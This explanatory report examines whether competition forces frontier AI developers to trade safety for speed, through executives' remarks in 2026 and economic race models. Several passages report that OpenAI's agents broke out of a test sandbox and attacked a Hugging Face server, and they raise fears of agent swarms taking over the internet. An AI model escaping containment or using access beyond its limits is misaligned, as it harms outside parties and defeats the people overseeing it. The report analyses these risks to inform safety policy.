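# Speed versus safety in frontier AI development: does commercial pressure force a choice?

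## The dispute over speed and safety in AI development

Frontier developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers compete hard for customers, investors and staff. Safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or building filters against misuse, takes time, people and computing power that could otherwise go into making the next model stronger or selling it sooner. This raises the worry that a careful company may fall behind a less careful one, and that if every company knows this, each may take less care than it would like to. Some industry leaders think this worry is mistaken, while others think it is serious enough that the whole industry should slow down.

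"Speed" can mean how fast a developer makes its models more capable or how fast it brings a model to release. A company can slow one without slowing the other, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using the word in different senses.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that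 in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their work, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which is legally difficult and needs government support. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wants the extra time for better operations, testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model)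 and alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend).

Anthropic has a large commercial stake in Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A limit on everyone tends to keep the leader in the lead, so the proposal could benefit Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. US Vice President JD Vance, who has little patience for international AI rules, said on a podcast that Amodei's fears were earnest and had nothing to do with capturing regulators, Zee News reported.

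Three days after the essay, Amodei repeated his case at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed later in the same keynote. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety is an engineering problem." He argued that an AI model, though complicated, is still a computing system, so companies should build good test environments and not release what they are not confident in. CBS News' *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Huang called choosing between innovation speed and safe products a "false choice" and saw no need for new laws because market forces were already in place. Business Today paraphrased him as adding that a company should pause, fix the problems and then continue if it feels that its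 development is becoming uncontrollable or its product isn't safe.

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it earns more when they build faster. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) reported that, in the same week, Huang told a summit convened by King Charles that the industry must prioritise safety, and also projected that chip sales would double.

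Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made the market argument more fully in a post on X on the day of Huang's speech. He argued that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (*Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, Hindustan Times, via AFP). Companies also face legal liability if their models cause harm. His example was Muse, a Meta model whose release the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, noted that Meta did not ask other labs to delay their models at the same time. Meta is also a developer, so a coordinated slowdown would bind it, and the agents that Zuckerberg expects customers to trust include Meta's own.

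Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also spoke at Dreamforce that day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he had already sided with Amodei on pacing and promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. On stage he welcomed coordination but objected to companies that offer to be responsible only if others are. "There should be no qualifier on that," he said, according to Zee News. Altman named nobody, but Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a market-leading developer that takes this position, expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Altman called the worst accident the company has seen, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. After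 that accident, and with Anthropic pulling ahead by Karpf's account, Altman had strong reason to promise good conduct without conditions.

These four men disagree less than the week's headlines suggested. All say, in some form, that a company should take the time it needs to make a model safe. All have also backed some form of outside scrutiny. Huang endorsed third-party safety auditors in a 23 September interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, which *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) summarised. They disagree about whether companies will hold back while their rivals press on, and whether anything beyond the companies' own judgement should make them.

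### Three claims that the debate runs together

Whether the choice between speed and safety is a false one depends on which of these is at issue:

- Technical tradeoff: a safety measure costs performance, computing or time, even for a developer with no rivals.
- Competitive tradeoff: a developer gives up further safety because it fears falling behind.
- Baseline requirement: there is a safety condition that a model must meet before release, whatever the deadline or the competition.

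Unlike the two tradeoffs, which are claims about what happens, the baseline requirement is a claim about what ought to happen. Evidence of corner-cutting therefore can't refute it, just as drivers who speed don't show that the speed limit is wrong.

Suppose a developer would spend six months testing a new model if it had no competitors, but tests for only four because a rival is about to launch. The six months are the technical tradeoff, and the two months it cuts are the competitive tradeoff. If the essential tests take three months, the developer has met the baseline requirement, though with less margin than it would have liked. If they take five, it has released a model that it should have held back. A company can therefore meet a baseline and still do less safety work because of its rivals, so Huang's view of the standard and Amodei's view of how companies behave can both be right.

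Huang's own advice concedes the technical tradeoff between speed and safety, because a company that pauses until it is confident is delayed by the length of the pause. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. The comparison is loose, since verifying a chip includes checking that it works at all. But Huang expects the labs' balance to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would be a very large expense even if it proved worthwhile. The most charitable reading of "false choice" is probably that safety work saves time overall, because a company that ships something dangerous will lose more time later than it saved.

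Zuckerberg goes further and treats alignment as part of what customers are buying. For some safety work this is surely right, since an assistant that deletes the wrong files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. But he is talking about agents that serve their users, and users aren't the only people a model can hurt. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer the agent that gives it. Hugging Face was not even part of the task OpenAI's agents were working on. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on other people, so the developer doesn't take it into account unless a court, a regulator or an angry public forces it to.

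The competitive tradeoff is much harder to observe, because it depends on what the same company would have done without rivals. Meta's delay of Muse shows that a developer in the middle of a race can give up several months, but it doesn't show whether Meta would have taken longer had it been alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, and it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have given up without competitors.

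Klein put the opposite view to Huang, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that intense competition discourages each company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejected the premise and said that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. He is right in the sense that no one forces them, but competition still creates a tradeoff if managers believe that waiting will lose them customers or their place at the frontier. Amodei plainly believes something similar. He presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage.

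That leaves the baseline requirement, which hardly anyone disputes in principle, but it is hard to decide whether a model has met it. Huang's test is the company's own confidence, but people judge that under a deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether they have lowered their standard since last month. Competition could therefore do a lot of damage without anyone breaking a promise. Outside evaluators matter because they could check the company's claim, though they would still need a standard to check it against and some consequence for failing.

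Vance said more bluntly that companies should stop if they think they are building Frankenstein. This is hard to fault as a statement of individual responsibility. Amodei answers that if careful developers don't build the technology, authoritarian powers will have it instead. That answer suits his interests as the head of an AI company. It also depends on how competitors respond to one another, since it assumes that others would carry on much as before if careful developers stopped.

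### From training to release

A frontier developer makes most of its safety decisions well before releasing a product, but much of the September argument was about whether to "ship", as if the danger began at release.

The developer first trains a model on a vast body of text and other data, then trains it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Time pressure can affect how carefully staff design those tasks and rewards, whether they stop to inspect the model partway through, and whether they halt an expensive run when something looks wrong. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of losing control depends largely on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. His evaluators would therefore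 examine training pipelines as well as finished models.

Internal use often comes next. Employees use a new model on the company's own code and experiments, sometimes as an agent with access to internal systems. Conditions on release don't yet apply, because the model has no customers or launch date. The company still has a strong incentive to hurry, since a model that speeds up research also brings forward the next model. If recursive self-improvement is as important as Amodei thinks, developers have the most to gain from moving quickly at this stage, which is also the one outsiders see least.

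Testing overlaps with both. Staff and outside evaluators try to find out whether the model can help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives its operators or ignores limits. A fixed launch date can shorten this work or leave no time to act on what it finds. Testing can itself be dangerous. According to Altman, as Constantin reports, OpenAI was running an older model on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) when the model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and hacked into a Hugging Face server. A rule about what may be sold would not have prevented that. Huang seems to accept this point. He told Klein that the incident exposed a containment problem as well as an alignment problem. He also said that if labs really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", which would make containment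 a baseline requirement for running an experiment.

Before release, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out dangerous answers, monitor use, or restrict the most powerful functions to vetted customers. Safeguards must also be tested, and they can annoy legitimate users, so a rival with a more permissive model puts pressure on the developer to finish them quickly and to loosen them. The developer may release the model in stages, first to a few selected customers and later to the public.

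In practice the steps form a loop. If a test reveals a problem, the developer can go back and retrain the model, which may take weeks or months, or add a filter and keep to the schedule. A filter is sometimes the right answer, but because it is nearly always faster, a company in a hurry will find it easier to persuade itself that a filter is enough.

Delaying a release does not necessarily slow research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported. That would slow only release and would not address internal use or a test that goes wrong, the two things that prompted Amodei's essay. From Zuckerberg's description, Meta's postponement of Muse was also a delay in release. His other pledge, to put most of Meta's computing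 power into serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, is closer to what Amodei is asking for.

### How competition became the centre of the debate

Before anyone had a general-purpose AI system to sell, researchers already worried that competition could compromise safety. In the 2010s some of them, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, built mathematical models of a hypothetical race in which rival teams skimp on safety to finish first.

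Anthropic's founders also feared that competition would drag safety standards down, but Amodei argued that it could pull them up too. In what he calls a race to the top, a company that is both careful and successful attracts the best staff, and others copy its practices to win them back. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He also admits that the strategy is awkward because it works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

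In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described a race that was out of control, and it brought newspaper coverage to a competitive tradeoff that had been discussed in the academic literature. The leading developers did not pause. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, extra time had become useful by 2026. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that the right moment to slow down came when Anthropic was ahead.

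As US vice president, Kamala Harris also rejected the idea that protecting the public meant giving up innovation, and she got large AI companies to make voluntary promises about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). Huang said something similar at Dreamforce, but the two disagreed about whether companies needed a regulator. By September 2026, Harris wanted Congress to set up an independent federal body to test and oversee powerful models, while Huang wanted no new laws.

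Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, started from the risk of a race to the bottom and examined a legal obstacle to reducing it that the early models had left out. Labs could reduce the risk by testing jointly and sharing information, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might deter them even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. The coordination step in Amodei's plan faces the same difficulty.

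In June 2026 Amodei called for government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the dangers of superintelligent systems, days before Amodei's essay. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, and he still believes in the race to the top, but he now also wants a common rule that binds all competing developers at once.

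## Economic models of competing developers

Economists model the tradeoff between speed and safety under competition by specifying what each developer wants, what it can choose and what it knows about the others. They look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no developer would do better by changing course alone, then add or remove rivals to see how safety changes. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and different models give conflicting answers to some basic questions, including whether an extra competitor reduces safety.

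### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Much of this literature starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and each decides once how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team faster and so more likely to finish first. The winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster, which would be bad for everyone. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster, and in equilibrium teams skimp on safety. Han and colleagues modelled much the same dilemma as a race game in 2020.

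This result depends on the value of coming first. A team that gained almost as much from a rival's success as from its own would have little reason to cut corners, and a team far enough ahead could be careful and still win. The danger is greatest when the teams are close and each badly wants to beat the others.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that such knowledge can either raise or lower the risk. If two developers learn that they are far apart, the leader has less need to cut safety and the laggard has little to gain from doing so. Learning that they are level raises the risk, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. Publishing every developer's progress would therefore not necessarily improve safety.

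*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limited budget, which each firm divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays its arrival. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms makes the industry as a whole move faster and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. This is probably because a firm benefits from its own safety spending only if it reaches AGI first. With many rivals it probably won't, so it spends on speed instead.

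They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI has gone from positive to negative for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 400 if there is one. One firm is going to build AGI regardless, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If a second firm joins, both hurry, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35%, and each firm is equally likely to win. The second firm expects to lose 120 if it stays out. If it joins, it expects to gain 32.5 from the prize and lose 140 from the risk of catastrophe, a net loss of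 107.5. So it joins, although both firms would be better off if neither built AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this view, a company can want a common rule for selfish reasons, and the rule can still make everyone safer. This allows a more charitable reading of executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it, and it bears on the suspicion that Amodei's proposal serves Anthropic.

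The budget also complicates the effect of resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it increases the danger only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms spend some of them on it. Limiting access to computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in consolidation, and in a cautious government-backed project that would encourage private firms to be careful too.

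I would be wary of drawing competition policy from this, though the theory itself gives the best reason for caution.

A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players after that makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Both of Polborn's models are reasonable, but a fourth or fifth competitor makes the race safer in this one and more dangerous in the later one.

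Competition can also slow a developer down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that rivalry can cause premature release, but can also cause delay when firms wait to learn from a rival's experience. A company that lets a competitor launch first may learn how people misuse the product while the competitor bears the consequences. This finding usefully qualifies the race models, but it concerns the speed of release rather than of capability development. Waiting also helps only with failures that the industry survives and can study.

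### When a firm would stop

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and try to explain why two firms that both want to stop might not.

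In this model, two firms advance at the same steady speed and watch each other, and each chooses when to stop for good, whereas developers in the earlier models decide only once. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits forever, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. After stopping, a firm still earns money from what it has already built, but its profit keeps falling for as long as its rival continues.

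At each moment, a firm compares the percentage gain in profit from advancing with the chance of disaster. If another month of development would raise its profits by 3% but carry a 2% chance of disaster, it continues. Once the chance of disaster exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided that its rival does not pull ahead. The firm counts only its own lost profits, not harm to anyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two stopping points bound how far the technology goes:

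- The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival has built nothing. In their model a rival's progress never weakens a firm's own incentive to advance, so the last firm still running has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.
- The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed that the rival would stay frozen at its current level. This belief is too optimistic, because it makes every step look like a step into the lead. When even that gain no longer outweighs the risk, the firm has no reason to go on.

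As long as each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes past the upper bound, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

In one of their examples, better technology enlarges the market at rate *β*, and *γ* measures how strongly a firm's market share depends on being ahead. Firms stop, at the latest, when the disaster rate reaches *β* + *γ*/2. If *β* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0, so that firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop at a disaster rate of 0.3. If *γ* is 1, they may continue until it reaches 0.8. Competition can therefore make firms tolerate almost three times the danger, but they still stop eventually.

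That limit can disappear when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Stopping first may then be worse than carrying on, and both firms can end up racing until disaster, even though each would gladly stop if the other did. When detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so they overshoot the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

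In a simplified version, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly news of a stop must arrive for firms to stop. The rate must exceed *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), where *λ* is the disaster rate, *r* is how heavily firms discount the future, *α* is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is now how much a rival's progress lowers it. A higher disaster rate lowers the required speed, so greater danger makes restraint easier. In their numerical example, a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average, and firms still stop if the news takes up to 15 units, because racing is so likely to end in disaster that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking.

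Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A developer that considers the danger imaginary would behave the same way. If trust is low, both firms race in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

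Faster detection does not always help in this case, because a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. When news is slow, they can stop together. When news is somewhat faster, they no longer can, because each prefers to wait and see. Detection must then become about four times faster again before stopping first is worthwhile.

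Hassabis's answer at Davos fits the case in which a firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If he and Amodei meant what they said, their problem was mostly verification and trust. But a company gives up nothing by offering to pause if everyone else does when nobody expects to have to follow through, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do.

A permanent stop also differs from what Amodei later proposed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a September follow-up that opens with his essay, lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety now improves by itself at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing capability no faster than safety improves.

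The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing would be. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms cannot sustain pacing. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not. Between these cutoffs, both are possible. When *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh examine a hazard of 0.9 in this case. Both firms would earn more if they both paced, but a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too, a difference of 1.5% that is enough to keep both racing.

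Two industries with the same technology and the same danger can therefore behave quite differently if their firms expect different things of each other. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other departs from it. The condition attached to a promise of restraint, which Altman objects to, can thus be what makes the restraint hold, although a company can also use it as an excuse.

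Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, it can race unnoticed until then and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten this delay, which supports the part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic adopted on its own. This is consistent with the finding that information can make a race worse. Learning that a rival is keeping an agreement encourages restraint, but if there is no agreement, learning that the rival is close behind may discourage it.

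This implies that, without government intervention, firms will slow down only if they themselves consider the danger large enough to outweigh the profits. A risk that the public would find intolerable can still be too small to slow any of them.

### A worked example with three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster labs go when they compete. His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power, or compute, to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

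A lab's payoff is the value of what it owns if no catastrophe has happened, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and discounted for late arrival. Every surviving lab has a business, and one also wins a commercial prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, and the businesses together make up the other half. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

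Gan compares labs that race with labs under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all of them and maximises their joint payoff:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
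| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule is what the labs would choose for their own profit, not for the public good, if they could hold one another to it. The gap between 75% and 5.8% is therefore a loss they inflict on themselves.

To see where the gap comes from, consider what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Gan adds up the monthly catastrophe rates over the takeoff period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). At 75%, *H* is about 1.39. Labs acting together accept another month if it lowers *H* by at least 0.25 percentage points, their monthly discount rate *r*. A racing lab demands a reduction of

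*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, while each lab counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

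One careful lab can do little about this alone. If it adopts the 0.06% research share by itself, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm will slow the others. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small relative to the labs' other business, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals speed up.

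The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan presents them as illustrative judgments rather than estimates. He also assumes the speed of the race rather than deriving it. He supposes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chooses *κ* to produce that share. The large role of the contest therefore mostly follows from his assumption that the race is fast.

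The calibration also fails in some plausible cases. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes labs choose a 50% research share. Gan notes that published median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the failure covers a good part of the range. The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, but they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than the full-speed probability. Labs may still race in these cases. With *κ* held at its original value, labs facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research.

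Gan also reports a milder case, in which full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe and a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Two other assumptions are more questionable than the headline inputs. The first is that waiting is very productive, with a year of safety research at the normal level cutting all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Without such learning, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not require it. Amodei applies the same condition when he says that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. The second assumption is that compute keeps doubling however slowly capability advances. It grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, which is why labs that devote 0.06% of it to research ever finish. Investors would probably not keep paying for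 this growth while the models barely improved. The version with a delay of at most 12 months is more plausible, but it still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

### More safety work without less speed

Governments might prefer to require more safety research without limiting speed. Gan tests this by making every lab give 25% of its compute to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share lowers the probability to 4.1%.

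He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In his model, the accord can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but it does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speed. This result follows from how he represents the accord, and he does not model how well its audits would work.

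The labs' response in Gan's model is probably exaggerated. The labs put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They accept this because their payoff excludes revenue during the takeoff period. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they could not shift nearly as much compute into research.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a single lab and a regulator, and asks whether additional safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change the date of any capability milestone. In the baseline, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the lab does more of the extra safety work early, when what it learns can protect against everything that follows.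 The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

This result is relevant to the dispute between Huang and Amodei because it describes a large gain in safety with no loss in the speed of capability research. The technical tradeoff remains, but it falls on customers, who get slower service, higher prices or tighter limits on use. Competition could make this hard to sustain, since customers may leave for a rival. Gan's companion model omits this risk because it represents rivals only as a limit on how late each milestone may be.

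Taking safety compute from capability research sometimes does less harm than taking it from customers. If a lab can turn its research compute over to customers as soon as the takeoff ends, delaying the takeoff hurts them a lot, and it makes sense to take safety compute from them now. If it can't, slowing research hurts them less. It also does less harm to cut research when research already absorbs more than about 64% of compute. Gan reports that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better place to cut.

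### What the models take for granted

These models assume a tradeoff between speed and safety, so they cannot show that one exists. Huang could accept every theorem in these papers and still call the choice a false one. Armstrong and colleagues assume that care slows a team down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed budget, so a firm that spends more on speed has less to spend on safety. Gan similarly divides a fixed stock of compute between the two.

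If Zuckerberg is right about what customers want, the assumption is wrong for at least some safety work, and competition could produce more of that work. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Gan acknowledges in his companion paper. If caution didn't put developers at a disadvantage, or even helped them compete, the race would be very different from the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

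Fudenberg and Koh are a partial exception. The firms in their model spend nothing on safety and weigh the profits from advancing against the danger. This avoids the fixed budget, but Fudenberg and Koh still assume that going further, or going faster than safety research, is dangerous. Gan's race model is limited in a different way, because it fixes safety effort in advance. He points out that labs free to choose would move compute from customers into safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model. The model can therefore explain why labs would go too fast, but not why they would neglect safety work.

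The models show that if safety requires time or resources and a lead is valuable, competition can reduce safety even when every manager understands the danger. They also show why a rule that applies to all companies can achieve more than the same restraint by one company.

The effect of competition on safety depends on how much time or money a developer would save by cutting safety work. A developer that would save almost nothing has little reason to cut it, however fierce the race. But if cutting it would save months, and a few months can decide who leads the industry, good intentions are unlikely to prevent the cuts.

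## An experiment on how people choose between speed and safety

The economic models predict what a self-interested developer would do in a race. People may calculate less well or care about more than the prize, so two researchers paid volunteers to play rival companies. The experiment was based on a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had devised several years earlier, in *To regulate or not*, to work out when regulating an AI race would help.

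### The race game

Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round both simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development costs 1 unit, while Unsafe development is free and 1.5 times as fast. The developers share a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed. If both choose Safe, each gets 2 units and keeps 1 after paying for safety. If both choose Unsafe, each keeps 2. If only one chooses Unsafe, it keeps 2.4, while the other gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6. Whatever its rival chooses, a developer earns 1.4 more in that round by choosing Unsafe.

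The developer that finishes first also wins a large prize. However, Unsafe development can cause a disaster that wipes out everything that developer has earned. The chance of disaster rises with the share of rounds in which the developer chose Unsafe.

An Unsafe developer also has a chance *p* of being found out in each round. If so, it sells nothing in that round, and a Safe rival takes the whole market. An Unsafe developer expects 2.4(1 − *p*) against a Safe rival and 2(1 − *p*²) against an Unsafe one. A Safe developer still gets 1 against a Safe rival, but expects 0.6 + 2.4*p* against an Unsafe one.

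| Chance of being found out | Safe rival: play Safe | Safe rival: play Unsafe | Unsafe rival: play Safe | Unsafe rival: play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Choosing Safe earns a player more per round than choosing Unsafe when *p* is above about 43% if the rival chooses Unsafe, or above about 58% if the rival chooses Safe. Zuckerberg's claim that careless labs will fall behind amounts to a claim that *p* is high.

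These figures leave out the final prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 units and the race lasts 100 rounds, so winning is worth an average of 100 units a round and losing a round's sales hardly matters. The risk of being found out restrains developers mainly in long races, where ordinary sales make up most of their potential earnings.

In short races, the outcome depends on the chance that constant Unsafe development leads to disaster. Above 33%, two developers would both do better if both were Safe. But when developers copy whoever earns more, Safe development prevails only above 78%. Between these figures, each developer has reason to race even though both end up worse off, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. They advise against it below 33%, but they count only the developers' own earnings as the benefit to society. Counting harm to anyone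 else would lower that threshold.

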